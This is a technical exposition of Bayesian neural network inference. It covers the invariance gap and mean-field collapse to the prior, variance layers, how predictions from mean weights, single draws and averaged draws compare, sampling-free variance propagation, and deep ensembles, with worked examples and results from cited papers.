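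Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, extended the argument to continuous symmetries. If $q_0$ is a mean-field posterior and $q_{\text{mix}}$ is the corresponding posterior that accounts for every change of weights to which the likelihood is indifferent, then

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q_{\text{mix}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q_{\text{mix}}).$$

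They call this difference the invariance gap and computed it exactly for a model that predicts $y$ as the average of $K$ weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. Each weight has a prior variance of $K$, so the average has a prior variance of 1 for any $K$. With ten observations, all equal to 1, and a noise variance of 0.06, the exact posterior for the average has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.08.

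Independent weights can match this only if the variance of every weight shrinks from $K$ to $K/172$. The invariance gap of such a fit grows by about 2.1 nats with each additional weight. With ten observations, any fit whose KL divergence from the prior exceeds 171 nats has a lower ELBO than the prior itself, and the fit with the right predictions passes this limit at about 80 weights.

The best mean-field fit therefore keeps the variances large. Its prediction is 0.99 ± 0.61 with 100 weights and 0.99 ± 0.99 with 10,000, the latter almost as uncertain as the prior. Kurle and colleagues describe the fit as reverting to the prior, but maximizing the ELBO directly shows that only the variances do. The best mean is 0.99 for every weight, however many there are, so the average of all the weights still has the right mean. With 10,000 weights, each has a standard deviation of about 99, so its distribution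 is practically the same as the prior.

A single Gaussian can also end up between two copies. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted mean lay halfway between the two when they were less than about five standard deviations apart, and settled on one of them when they were farther apart. They also proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the nearest equivalent copy gets closer, relative to the length of the weight vector, as the layer gets wider. This doesn't prove that wide networks fall below the threshold, because the threshold depends on the distance relative to the posterior's standard deviation.

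The smallest example is $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, trained on the function $\alpha|x|$. The best weights are $(\alpha, -\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha, \alpha)$. A mean-field fit halfway between these symmetric solutions has two zero means, so its posterior is variance-only. Because ReLU removes negative values, its average output is positive even when the weight has zero mean. Two zero-mean weights with standard deviation $s$ give an average output of $0.80\,s|x|$, which has the same shape as the target. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the fit's averaged prediction had a squared error of 0.18, while always predicting zero would give 1.33.

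Gelberg and colleagues also trained with an objective that accounts for the copies. It reduced the error from 0.18 to 0.12, but the results varied between runs by more than this reduction. On MNIST, accuracy improved by 0.03 percentage points with 5 hidden units and by 0.12 points, to 95.55%, with 30.

Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead fixed some weights at constants, in a pattern that makes every unit distinguishable. On a small data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, this cut the test error of a mean-field fit from 0.115 to 0.076. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen weights cut it to 0.096, about half the improvement. This also makes units distinguishable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of symmetry.

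### Collapse to the prior

In the averaging model, the means survived because 10,000 tiny means can add up with almost no penalty. With a hidden layer of tanh units, the means disappear too. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for any fixed data set, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the width goes to infinity. The proof covers fully connected networks of any depth with standard normal priors, an odd activation function of bounded slope and a Gaussian likelihood with constant noise. The exact posterior's predictions continue to fit the data.

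The proof first shows that the KL divergence from the best fit to the prior has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the width. The prior is one of the available fits and has a KL divergence of zero, so the best fit must improve on the prior's expected log-likelihood by at least its own KL divergence. That improvement can't exceed the gap between the prior's expected log-likelihood and the log-likelihood of a perfect fit. For two observations of −1 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the bound is at most 20 nats in a network with one tanh layer.

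The second step shows that a given KL divergence has less and less influence on the output as the network gets wider. The networks divide each sum over $M$ hidden units by $\sqrt{M}$ to keep the size of the output stable. With one hidden layer, no biases and an input of 1, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[w_{2,j}]\; \mathbb{E}[\tanh(w_{1,j})].$$

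Because tanh is odd, a unit whose incoming weight has mean zero contributes nothing to the average output. For any other unit, $\mathbb{E}[\tanh(w_{1,j})]$ is no larger in magnitude than the mean of $w_{1,j}$. For an average output of 1, the products of the incoming and outgoing means must therefore add up to at least $\sqrt{M}$. The KL term includes half the square of each mean, and $\tfrac12(a^2 + b^2)$ is never less than $ab$, so the means add at least $\sqrt{M}$ nats to it, which is 10 nats for 100 units and 100 nats for 10,000. Fitting the two observations gains at most 20 nats, so at a width of 10,000 the average output can't exceed 0.2.

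Coker and colleagues prove a similar bound for the average squared output, so information in the variances is also lost in the collapse. For a Gaussian likelihood, the fit to the data depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs. Once both are close to the prior's, moving away from the prior doesn't improve the fit, and the KL divergence goes to zero. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic one for two classes, they proved only that the means and variances converge.

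Mean-field posteriors that avoid the collapse exist, but they don't have the highest ELBO. Coker and colleagues cite earlier work showing that mean-field networks with two hidden layers can represent almost any mean and variance of the outputs if they are wide enough.

The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU. If every weight keeps its prior distribution except that each output weight's mean moves to $1/\sqrt{M}$, the KL divergence from the prior is $M \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac1M = \tfrac12$ nat at any width. The average output is then the average of a ReLU unit under the prior, which for one input and a bias is $0.40\sqrt{1 + x^2}$, or 0.40 at $x = 0$ and 1.26 at $x = 3$. Coker and colleagues chose data close to such a curve and showed that the best fit stays away from the prior however wide the network is. The counterexample and a variance layer both rely on ReLU turning a zero-mean input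 into an output whose mean depends on the input's variance.

ReLU networks can still stay close to the prior. In the experiments of Coker and colleagues, a very wide ReLU network did so on an ordinary set of two observations, although it fitted the constructed data. On the other data sets, ReLU networks fitted worse as they got wider, though it wasn't clear that they were converging to the prior.

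Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size. In the example above, guaranteeing an average output within 0.01 of zero takes 4 million hidden units, but in their experiment with observations of −1 and 1, the average came that close at a width of about 1,000. The guarantee also weakens quickly with more data, because the width must grow faster than $N^{L+1}$ for $N$ examples and $L$ hidden layers. For 60,000 examples and one hidden layer, $N^2$ is 3.6 billion. Mean-field training with IVON works well on ImageNet and on language models, so collapse is mainly a danger for wide networks with little data. A common remedy is to reduce the weight of the KL term, and Coker and colleagues suggest this may help by undoing the excessive pull towards the prior.

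Variance layers escape the theorem because it assumes a fixed standard normal prior, whereas their priors don't penalize a zero-mean weight for its variance.

### Telling the cases apart

Mean-weight predictions can't separate these cases, because they are useless in all three. The variances and the averaged prediction are more informative:

| Posterior with zero means | Variances of single weights | Averaged prediction |
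|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior of a symmetric network | Often close to the prior's | Fits the data |
| Mean-field fit that has collapsed | Equal to the prior's | Same as under the prior |
| Trained variance layer | Differ from weight to weight | Fits the data |

A posterior can have the same variances as the prior without having ignored the data. In an exact posterior, the information can be in the covariances, and in the averaging model it was in means too small to notice. Averaging predictions over draws from the joint posterior shows whether the posterior has ignored the data. Drawing each weight separately would lose the covariances, as in the two-weight example.

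The variances in a variance layer often can't be compared with the prior's, because a fitted prior equals the posterior whether or not the layer has learned anything useful, and the log-uniform prior has no finite variance. One can instead compare the variances with one another. If they all equalled $\sigma^2$, every activation would have variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2$, and the layer could pass on only the overall size of its input. For an image, that is roughly its brightness, which is far too little to recognize digits. The LeNet-5 classifier with one zero-mean layer recognized digits almost perfectly, so the variances in that layer must differ in ways that depend on the data.

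That conclusion follows only if all the information must pass through the variance layer. In a network with skip connections, the averaged prediction could be accurate even if the layer contributed nothing. One could test whether the layer contributes by shuffling the fitted variances among its weights. Accuracy should drop only if the network uses the differences between them.

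## Predicting from mean weights, from one draw and from an average of draws

A network with a weight posterior $q(w)$ can make three kinds of prediction for an input $x$. The mean-weight prediction uses the mean of every weight, the single-draw prediction uses one set of weights drawn from $q(w)$, and the averaged prediction averages the class probabilities from $S$ independent draws.

| Prediction | Formula | Passes through the network |
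|---|---|---|
| Mean-weight | $p(y \mid x, \mathbb{E}_q[w])$ | 1 |
| Single-draw | $p(y \mid x, w^{(1)})$ | 1 |
| Averaged | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w^{(s)})$ | $S$ |

The number of passes mostly determines how much computation a prediction takes. If only a late layer has random weights, the layers before it give the same output for every draw and need to run only once. Sampling usually requires storing a mean and a variance for each weight, while the mean-weight prediction needs only the mean. A variance layer stores only the variance, so it takes no more memory than an ordinary layer.

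With more draws, the averaged prediction approaches the exact average over $q$. The mean-weight prediction averages the weights first and then computes the output. In general, this equals the exact average only if the output is linear in the weights.

### A guarantee for the log loss

The log loss is the negative log-likelihood of a single prediction. If $p_1, \dots, p_S$ are the probabilities that the draws give to the correct class, then

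$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(-\ln p_s\right).$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average loss of the single draws. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on it runs below the curve. The average of the logarithms of two numbers is therefore never larger than the logarithm of their average, and the same holds for more than two numbers.

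Suppose three draws assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. The averaged probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. Most of the difference comes from the third draw, whose confident mistake has a high loss on its own but only lowers the averaged probability from 0.7 to 0.5.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) state a more general version in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* Whatever the true outcome probabilities are, the averaged prediction has a lower expected log loss than its members do on average, unless all members make the same prediction.

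The guarantee compares the averaged prediction only with the average single draw. The first draw above had a loss of 0.11, much lower than the averaged prediction's, but nobody can pick it out without knowing the correct class. The inequality doesn't cover the mean-weight prediction, which can be better or worse than the averaged one.

Variational training minimizes the average loss of single draws plus the KL term. On the training data, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of single draws. For the LeNet-5 network with one zero-mean layer, the data term was −4.0, so its averaged predictions have a total loss of at most 4.0 nats over all 60,000 training images.

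### Accuracy and the number of draws

Accuracy has no such guarantee, because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. Suppose there are two classes and three draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1. Two of the three draws are right, but the averaged probability is 0.37, so the averaged prediction is wrong. Its log loss is still lower, at 0.99 compared with a mean of 1.22 for the three draws. Averaging usually raises accuracy over single draws, because mistaken draws often favour different wrong classes while the correct class gets some probability from all of them.

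Averaging also makes predictions less confident. The averaged prediction's highest class probability can't exceed the average of the draws' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the draws favour different classes. This improves calibration if the draws are overconfident and can worsen it if they aren't.

An average of $S$ draws is still random. Its standard deviation is that of a single draw divided by $\sqrt{S}$, so quadrupling the number of draws halves it. If each draw is equally likely to give 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.33 around the true average of 0.5. The standard deviation falls to 0.07 for an average of 20 draws and 0.02 for an average of 200.

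The effect on the log loss shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $1/S$. In the same example, the expected loss is 1.03 with one draw, 0.85 with two and 0.70 with 20, and it never falls below 0.69. Adding a draw never raises the expected loss. Accuracy is more sensitive when two classes have nearly the same averaged probability, because a small sampling error can change which one is predicted.

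### Averaging too early

The averaged prediction is the mean of the network's final outputs over several weight draws. Averaging earlier can destroy the signal in a variance layer, because the weights all have a mean of zero, and so does each of the layer's activations for every input.

In the two-pixel example, the best rule was to choose class A if a unit's activation was more than 0.65 from zero. Averaging the activation over 20 draws divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$, from 3 to 0.67 for class A and from 0.3 to 0.07 for class B. The same rule would then mistake about two thirds of the class-A images for class B, compared with 17% for a single draw. Averaging over more draws would increase this error rate.

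Averaging after a ReLU does less harm because the average output still differs between the classes, at 1.20 for class A and 0.12 for class B. With tanh and no biases, the average is zero again, and in such a network even averaging the logits removes the information about the class. In the earlier example, the correct class has a logit of 5 or −5 equally often and the other nine have logits of 0. The averaged logits are all zero, so every class gets a probability of 0.1, whereas averaging the probabilities gives the correct class 0.47.

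Averaging logits also never gives a higher log loss than single draws give on average, by Jensen's inequality, because the log loss is convex in the logits. In this example, the averaged logits have a loss of 2.30, compared with an average of 3.63 for single draws and only 0.75 for the averaged probabilities. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* describes its method as averaging logits. Averaging logits instead of probabilities makes little difference when the draws are similar, as they are with a narrow posterior around informative means.

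### Accuracy of the 2019 classifiers

Neklyudov and colleagues measured the accuracy of all three predictions for their variance networks and for networks of the same architecture trained with ordinary dropout:

| Data set | Network | One draw | Mean weights | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dropout | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Variance | 98.2% | 11.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 91.0% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
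| CIFAR-10 | Variance | 91.3% | 10.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 77.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Variance | 76.9% | 5.0% | 82.2% |

With 20 draws, the variance networks were about as accurate as the dropout networks. On CIFAR-100 they were 0.5 percentage points ahead, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points with 10,000 test images, so the difference is not evidence of an advantage.

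The comparison looks worse for variance networks if there is time for only one pass, because a dropout network can use its mean weights while a variance network must use a single draw. Using a single draw loses 1.2 points on MNIST, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100.

The 2019 networks probably learned CIFAR-100's coarse labels, which group its hundred classes into 20, although Neklyudov and colleagues list the data set only as CIFAR-100. Always giving the same answer would score exactly 5% on the coarse labels, which matches the 5.0% reported, but only 1% on the hundred classes. Accuracies around 80% also fit 20 classes better, since a much deeper network that Sklaviadis and colleagues trained in 2026 reached about 75% on all hundred.

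How much a network loses with mean weights depends on the form of its posterior. For the five LeNet-5 posteriors whose ELBOs differed so much, the MNIST accuracies were:

| Posterior | Mean weights | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Means fixed at zero | 11.3% | 99.4% |
| One $\alpha$ per layer | 11.3% | 99.2% |
| One $\alpha$ per unit | 11.3% | 99.2% |
| One $\alpha$ per weight | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ per weight | 99.2% | 99.2% |

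The accuracy from averaging over draws is nearly the same in every row, so we can't use it to determine where a network stores what it has learned. With one $\alpha$ per weight, predicting from the mean weights was 2.8 points less accurate than averaging over draws. That network apparently stored most of its information in the means and some in the variances.

Neklyudov and colleagues also plotted histograms of the accuracy of individual draws and of averages over 200 draws, for LeNet-5 on MNIST. Nearly all the values lie between about 97.5% and 99.5%, and the averages are clearly higher. They conclude that all draws classify well. The histogram shows this only if each set of weights classified all the test images. If every image had its own noise, as in training, one run over the test set would use thousands of different sets, and a few bad ones would barely change the accuracy.

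### Ordinary posteriors in 2026

The dropout networks in the first table predict better with mean weights than with a single draw. Recent results for IVON show the same, and averaging predictions over draws is often only slightly better than using the mean weights.

Hülskamp and colleagues used IVON to train prior-data fitted networks. Such a network trains on a very large number of synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. The next table gives the mean log probability of the correct class over 170 real classification data sets, for networks of three sizes. This is the log loss with its sign reversed, so values closer to zero are better.

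| Prediction | 1.5 million weights | 2 million weights | 9 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | −0.4464 | −0.4463 | −0.4338 |
| 1 draw | −0.4558 | −0.4488 | −0.4360 |
| 8 draws | −0.4493 | −0.4470 | −0.4332 |
| 16 draws | −0.4488 | −0.4465 | −0.4330 |
| 32 draws | −0.4484 | −0.4460 | −0.4330 |
| 64 draws | −0.4489 | −0.4459 | −0.4329 |

Predicting from a single draw was significantly worse than predicting from the mean weights at every network size. Averaging 64 draws was still slightly worse than using the mean weights for the smallest network and slightly better for the other two, but none of these differences was significant. The only significant improvement over the mean weights was 0.0003, for the middle network with 32 draws. Using more than 64 draws is unlikely to help, because in the largest network eight draws gave 90% of the improvement from one draw to 64.

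The result was different on another collection of 30 data sets. With 1,000 labelled rows, a size used in training, averaging 64 draws improved the log density by 2.5% for the smallest network and by 0.2% for the largest. With 10,000 rows, far more than in training, averaging didn't help any of the networks. The gain may shrink with network size partly because Hülskamp and colleagues gave the largest network an effective sample size ten times that of the smallest, which narrows the posterior.

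*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* tests a language model that answers questions about sound recordings. Its accuracy over all questions was 81.0% both with mean weights and with eight draws. Averaging eight draws improved the probabilities, lowering the expected calibration error from 11.2% to 9.5% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.67 to 0.61. With four draws or fewer, accuracy could be lower than with mean weights. Making the draws less noisy at prediction time raised accuracy slightly but worsened calibration. In a variance layer, reducing the noise would also reduce the signal.

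Averaging helped more in the image classifiers of Sklaviadis and colleagues, again with IVON:

| Data set | Accuracy, mean weights | Accuracy, averaged | Calibration error, mean weights | Calibration error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 92.6% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.7% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the negative log-likelihood also fell from 1.15 to 0.88. On MNIST, the mean weights were already well calibrated, and averaging made calibration worse.

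This pattern follows from where the learned information is stored. In an ordinary posterior, the mean weights are already a good network, and a draw is that network plus noise. To a first approximation, the noise pushes the output up as often as down, so averaging cancels it and gives the mean-weight prediction. A smaller effect remains because the network's output is a curved function of its weights. If the logit of a two-class network has mean 2 and variance 1, the mean weights give a probability of about 0.88 and the average over many draws gives about 0.84. The lower confidence helps if the network is overconfident. With few draws, the leftover noise can outweigh this benefit, making the averaged prediction worse than the mean-weight one.

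The mean weights of a variance network are useless for prediction, so the network has to sample its weights. One draw is already fairly accurate, and averaging the predictions from more draws reduces the noise, but it takes several draws to match an ordinary network. Averaging is optional for an ordinary posterior, whose mean weights can make useful predictions on their own.

### One pass instead of many

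Sampling-free methods try to approximate the averaged prediction in one pass. Each layer receives the mean and variance of every input and computes the mean and variance of every output by formula. For a unit whose inputs have means $m_i$ and variances $v_i$, and whose weights have means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the activation has

$$\text{mean} = \sum_i \mu_i m_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i \left[\sigma_i^2 m_i^2 + (\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2)\, v_i\right],$$

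leaving out the bias. The first term in the variance is the one from the local reparameterization trick, and the second comes from the uncertainty of the inputs. An earlier example had inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −1, and weight standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1, which gave a variance of 0.08. If each input also has a variance of 0.1, the second term adds 0.13, for a total of 0.21.

Non-linearities are harder, and the usual shortcut, the delta method, replaces the non-linearity with its tangent line at the input's mean. The output's mean is then the non-linearity applied to the input's mean, and the output's variance is the input's variance times the square of the slope. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, this gives an output mean of 0.5. The correct value is 0.70, because the ReLU sets negative draws to zero.

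Streamlining, a 2025 method, uses such straight-line approximations for non-linearities and normalization layers. The mean of every activation therefore equals its value in the mean-weight network, and the weight variances affect only the spread around that mean. They can change the predicted probabilities only at the final softmax.

Calibrated variance propagation, which *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* introduced in June 2026, lets the variances change the means throughout the network. It differs from Streamlining in three ways:

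- **Non-linearities.** It computes the output's mean and variance from formulas for a Gaussian input, which are exact for ReLU.
- **Normalization.** Layer normalization divides activations by their spread across the units. Noise increases that spread, so the method adds the activations' average variance to the squared spread of their means.
- **Scale factors.** Approximation errors build up from layer to layer, partly because the method ignores correlations between units. It therefore multiplies the variances by a factor before key layers and chooses the factors that minimize the negative log-likelihood on held-out data.

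At the end, it draws logits from the resulting Gaussian and averages their softmax probabilities, which takes almost no time because the rest of the network doesn't run again.

The tests used networks trained with IVON. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for ViT-Base, an image classifier with 86 million weights, on CIFAR-100. Times are relative to one sampled pass, and lower negative log-likelihoods (NLL) are better.

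| Method | Time, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | NLL, ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.49 |
| 2 draws | 2.0 | 76.4% | 0.91 | 2.0 | 87.0% | 0.49 |
| 4 draws | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 4.0 | 87.5% | 0.46 |
| Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 2.3 | 87.2% | 0.48 |
| Calibrated variance propagation | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 2.6 | 88.1% | 0.42 |

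Two draws were less accurate than the mean weights on both data sets. Calibrated variance propagation had the best accuracy and the lowest negative log-likelihood on both, and it took less time than four draws.

The method also made it easier to identify doubtful cases and leave them unanswered. Coverage at 0.5% risk is the largest share of cases a model can answer, starting with the most confident, while keeping its error rate below 0.5%. On a test of whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, coverage was 8.5% with mean weights, 8.2% with Streamlining, 14.0% with four draws and 14.6% with calibrated variance propagation. The last two have standard errors of about 2.6 points, so the 0.6-point difference between them could be due to chance.

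The fitted scale factors account for much of the advantage. Calibrated variance propagation averaged 78.8% accuracy over six benchmarks with them and 78.4% without them, the same as Streamlining. The sampled predictions didn't get a comparable adjustment. Averaging four draws also gave better calibration on a data set of questions about pictures. The comparison used small numbers of draws, and averaging more would probably give better results but take more computation.

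### Sampling-free prediction with a variance layer

Any method that keeps the mean-weight network's activations fails on a variance layer, because the layer's mean activations are zero for every image. The means in all later layers, including the logits, are then the same for every image, and only the variances can differ.

If a ReLU follows, the delta method usually loses the variances as well. The ReLU has a kink at zero, where software normally sets the slope to 0. The delta method multiplies the variance by the square of that slope, so no variance remains and the prediction is the same for every image.

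With a slope of 1, the delta method would pass the variances on but lose the signs of the later weights. Suppose the next layer adds the unit's output to the logit of class A and subtracts it from the logit of class B. For a class-A image in the two-pixel example, the logits average 1.20 and −1.20 over many draws, which favors class A. The delta method gives both logits a mean of zero and, because it squares the weights, a variance of 9, so its output doesn't distinguish the classes.

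Layer normalization causes a further problem because its linear approximation divides by the spread of the means across units. After a variance layer, this spread is zero, so the divisor is only the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero, and the variances become enormous.

In theory, the formulas of calibrated variance propagation avoid these failures. For a variance layer with known inputs, they give the activation a mean of 0 and a variance of $\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$, which are exact. For an activation with standard deviation $s$, the ReLU formula then gives a mean of $0.40\,s$ and a variance of $0.34\,s^2$. In the two-pixel example, the formulas give the same means and spreads as sampling, but in a single pass. With tanh and no biases, the means would still be zero, so only the variances could carry information about the input.

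Nobody has reported testing this. The published results cover only IVON's posteriors, whose noise is small compared with that of a variance layer. Units in the same layer receive the same noisy inputs, so their errors are correlated, and ignoring that correlation matters more when the noise is large. The scale factors mainly adjust the uncertainty in an ordinary network, but a factor between a variance layer and a ReLU would change the signal, because the mean after the ReLU is proportional to the standard deviation of its input.

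## Averaging separately trained networks

The averages so far used draws from one fitted posterior. A deep ensemble instead averages the predictions of networks trained separately on the same data, from different random starts and usually with the examples in a different order. Each member has fixed weights, so a prediction takes one pass per member. The log loss guarantee applies to averaging members as it does to averaging draws.

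Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017. The idea came from the bootstrap, which trains each model on a resampled copy of the data, but for neural networks different random starts were enough, and resampling could even hurt performance. Gillis and Trappenberg give five as the usual number of networks, with diminishing returns beyond that. The main drawback is that five networks need five times the computation and storage of one, while a Gaussian posterior needs only one training run, after which any number of networks can be drawn from it.

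### Different weights and different predictions

Averaging helps only if the networks make different predictions, and networks with different weights can still make the same ones. For example, consider a classifier that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative, trained on data where the two inputs were always equal. The table compares two pairs of such classifiers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle.

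| Weights of the pair | Cosine similarity | Sums for input (1, 1) | Sums for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and −2 |
| (1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1) | 0.994 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 1.9 and 1.9 |

The classifiers with weights at right angles agree on every input like those in the training data, so averaging them doesn't help there. They disagree only on inputs like (1, −1), which were not in the training data. The two classifiers with nearly identical weights give opposite answers on every input like those in the training data.

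Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much image classifiers differ in their weights and in their predictions. They measured the difference in predictions as the share of test images that two networks labelled differently. Networks trained from different random starts had weight vectors almost at right angles, and their predictions differed. Fort and colleagues then built populations around a single trained network in four ways: with dropout, with independent Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last training steps, with Gaussians that included covariances, and by stepping in random directions. These networks could have weights far from the original's, but they predicted much the same labels.

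A less accurate network disagrees with others more often because it makes more mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate. A disagreement of 10% becomes 1.0 for a network that is 90% accurate, but 0.25 for one that is 60% accurate. Separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any of the four populations, and the gap was larger for harder data sets and more powerful networks.

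Their Gaussians had informative means. If the entries of a weight vector have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, two draws of the vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. For a large variance layer, the similarity is close to 0 because the products of independent zero-mean weights average out. By this measure, two draws from a variance layer differ as much as two separately trained networks.

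The draws still share the same variances and the same weights in all other layers. In the two-pixel example, two draws disagree about a class-A image 28% of the time if the layer has one unit, 0.8% of the time with four units and less than 0.01% with eight, although their weights are unrelated in all three cases. Draws from a wide variance layer can therefore have very different weights but compute nearly the same function, and much of the disagreement between them is sampling noise rather than a difference between solutions.

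The accuracies that Neklyudov and colleagues measured are indirect evidence for this account. On CIFAR-10, averaging 20 draws raised the variance network's accuracy by 2.1 points over a single draw, and the dropout network's by 2.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 5.3 and 4.2 points. The variance network's draws thus behaved much like dropout draws, which stayed close to one solution in tests by Fort and colleagues. In their experiments with adversarial attacks, Neklyudov and colleagues also trained several variance networks separately and averaged their predictions.

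Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, show that forcing weights apart can leave predictions almost unchanged. They trained one network, froze it, and trained several alternative last layers on top. These last layers tend to converge to the same function. A penalty that pushed the weights of 32 last layers towards right angles raised their weight diversity, one minus the average absolute cosine similarity, from 0.04 to 0.98. To measure prediction diversity, they computed the variance of the predicted probabilities across members. The next table gives its square root, the typical deviation of a member's class probability from the average, for ten members on five classes of CIFAR-10:

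| Method | Typical deviation, percentage points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 11.9% |
| Last layers with weights at right angles | 0.7 | 13.5% |
| Last layers with decorrelated activations | 9.6 | 9.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 14.9 | 3.5% |

The third method penalizes correlations between the members' activations, which affects their predictions more directly than a penalty on weights. But more disagreement isn't always better. On five digits of MNIST, decorrelating the activations gave twice the prediction variance of the deep ensemble, but its calibration error was 0.9%, compared with 0.4% for the deep ensemble and 0.2% for a single network.

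### Two readings of a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble approximates the predictive distribution under a Bayesian interpretation that Gillis and Trappenberg trace to Wilson and Izmailov's 2020 work. If the exact posterior has two separate regions of equal probability, and networks in one give a photograph a probability of about 0.9 of showing a cat while networks in the other give 0.5, the Bayesian prediction is 0.7. A thousand draws from a Gaussian around the first region average to 0.9, while an ensemble with one member from each region averages to 0.7. Additional draws from the same region add little, so a few networks from different regions can approximate the predictive distribution better than many draws from one.

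An ensemble can weight the regions wrongly, because ordinary training does not guarantee that members land in a region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the first region held 75% of the probability, the Bayesian prediction would be 0.8, but an ensemble whose members landed equally often in each region would still predict 0.7. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly note that the method lacks the formal justification of variational inference or sampling, although Wild and colleagues established a more rigorous link to variational inference in 2023.

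Anchored ensembles, which Pearce and colleagues proposed in 2020, bring the procedure closer to Bayes' rule. Each member draws its own set of weights from the prior, and a penalty pulls it towards that draw during training. In the earlier one-weight model, a member with anchor $w_0$ minimizes

$$\tfrac12(2w - 1)^2 + \tfrac12(w - w_0)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{2 + w_0}{5}.$$

When the anchors are drawn from the standard normal prior, the members' weights average 0.4, the exact posterior mean, but their standard deviation is 0.2 instead of the posterior's 0.45. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each member's training label would raise the standard deviation to 0.45. If a weight has no effect on the predictions for the training data, each member's weight stays at its anchor, so the spread matches the prior's without any correction.

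The frequentist reading instead concerns how much the fitted network would change if the training data or the training run had been different. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) estimate this with the bootstrap, repeatedly giving every training example a random importance and retraining. They then compute the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero when all networks predict the same probabilities. They prove that, under standard statistical conditions, this quantity approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the amount of data grows. For a logistic regression with two parameters, 100 refitted models looked very similar to 100 draws from the exact posterior.

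The bootstrap estimate splits exactly into two parts. One measures how predictions vary with the random seed when the data stay the same, and the other measures how they vary with the data after averaging over seeds. A deep ensemble changes only the seed, so it can capture only the first part. To measure both, Jain and Bates trained one ensemble on the full data and another on each of many reweighted versions of the data. With 25 members and 25 versions, this takes 650 networks per data set. For ImageNet they used ten members and ten versions.

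| Data set | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Ensemble as a share of both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The ratios in the middle columns are slopes of lines fitted across test points, and the last column is a rough calculation from them. Jain and Bates conclude that variation between seeds makes up most of the epistemic uncertainty and that deep ensembles capture it. The ensemble also ranked test points in nearly the same order as the part due to seeds, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. However, it captured only about half of the estimated uncertainty on the skin lesion task, which had by far the fewest examples.

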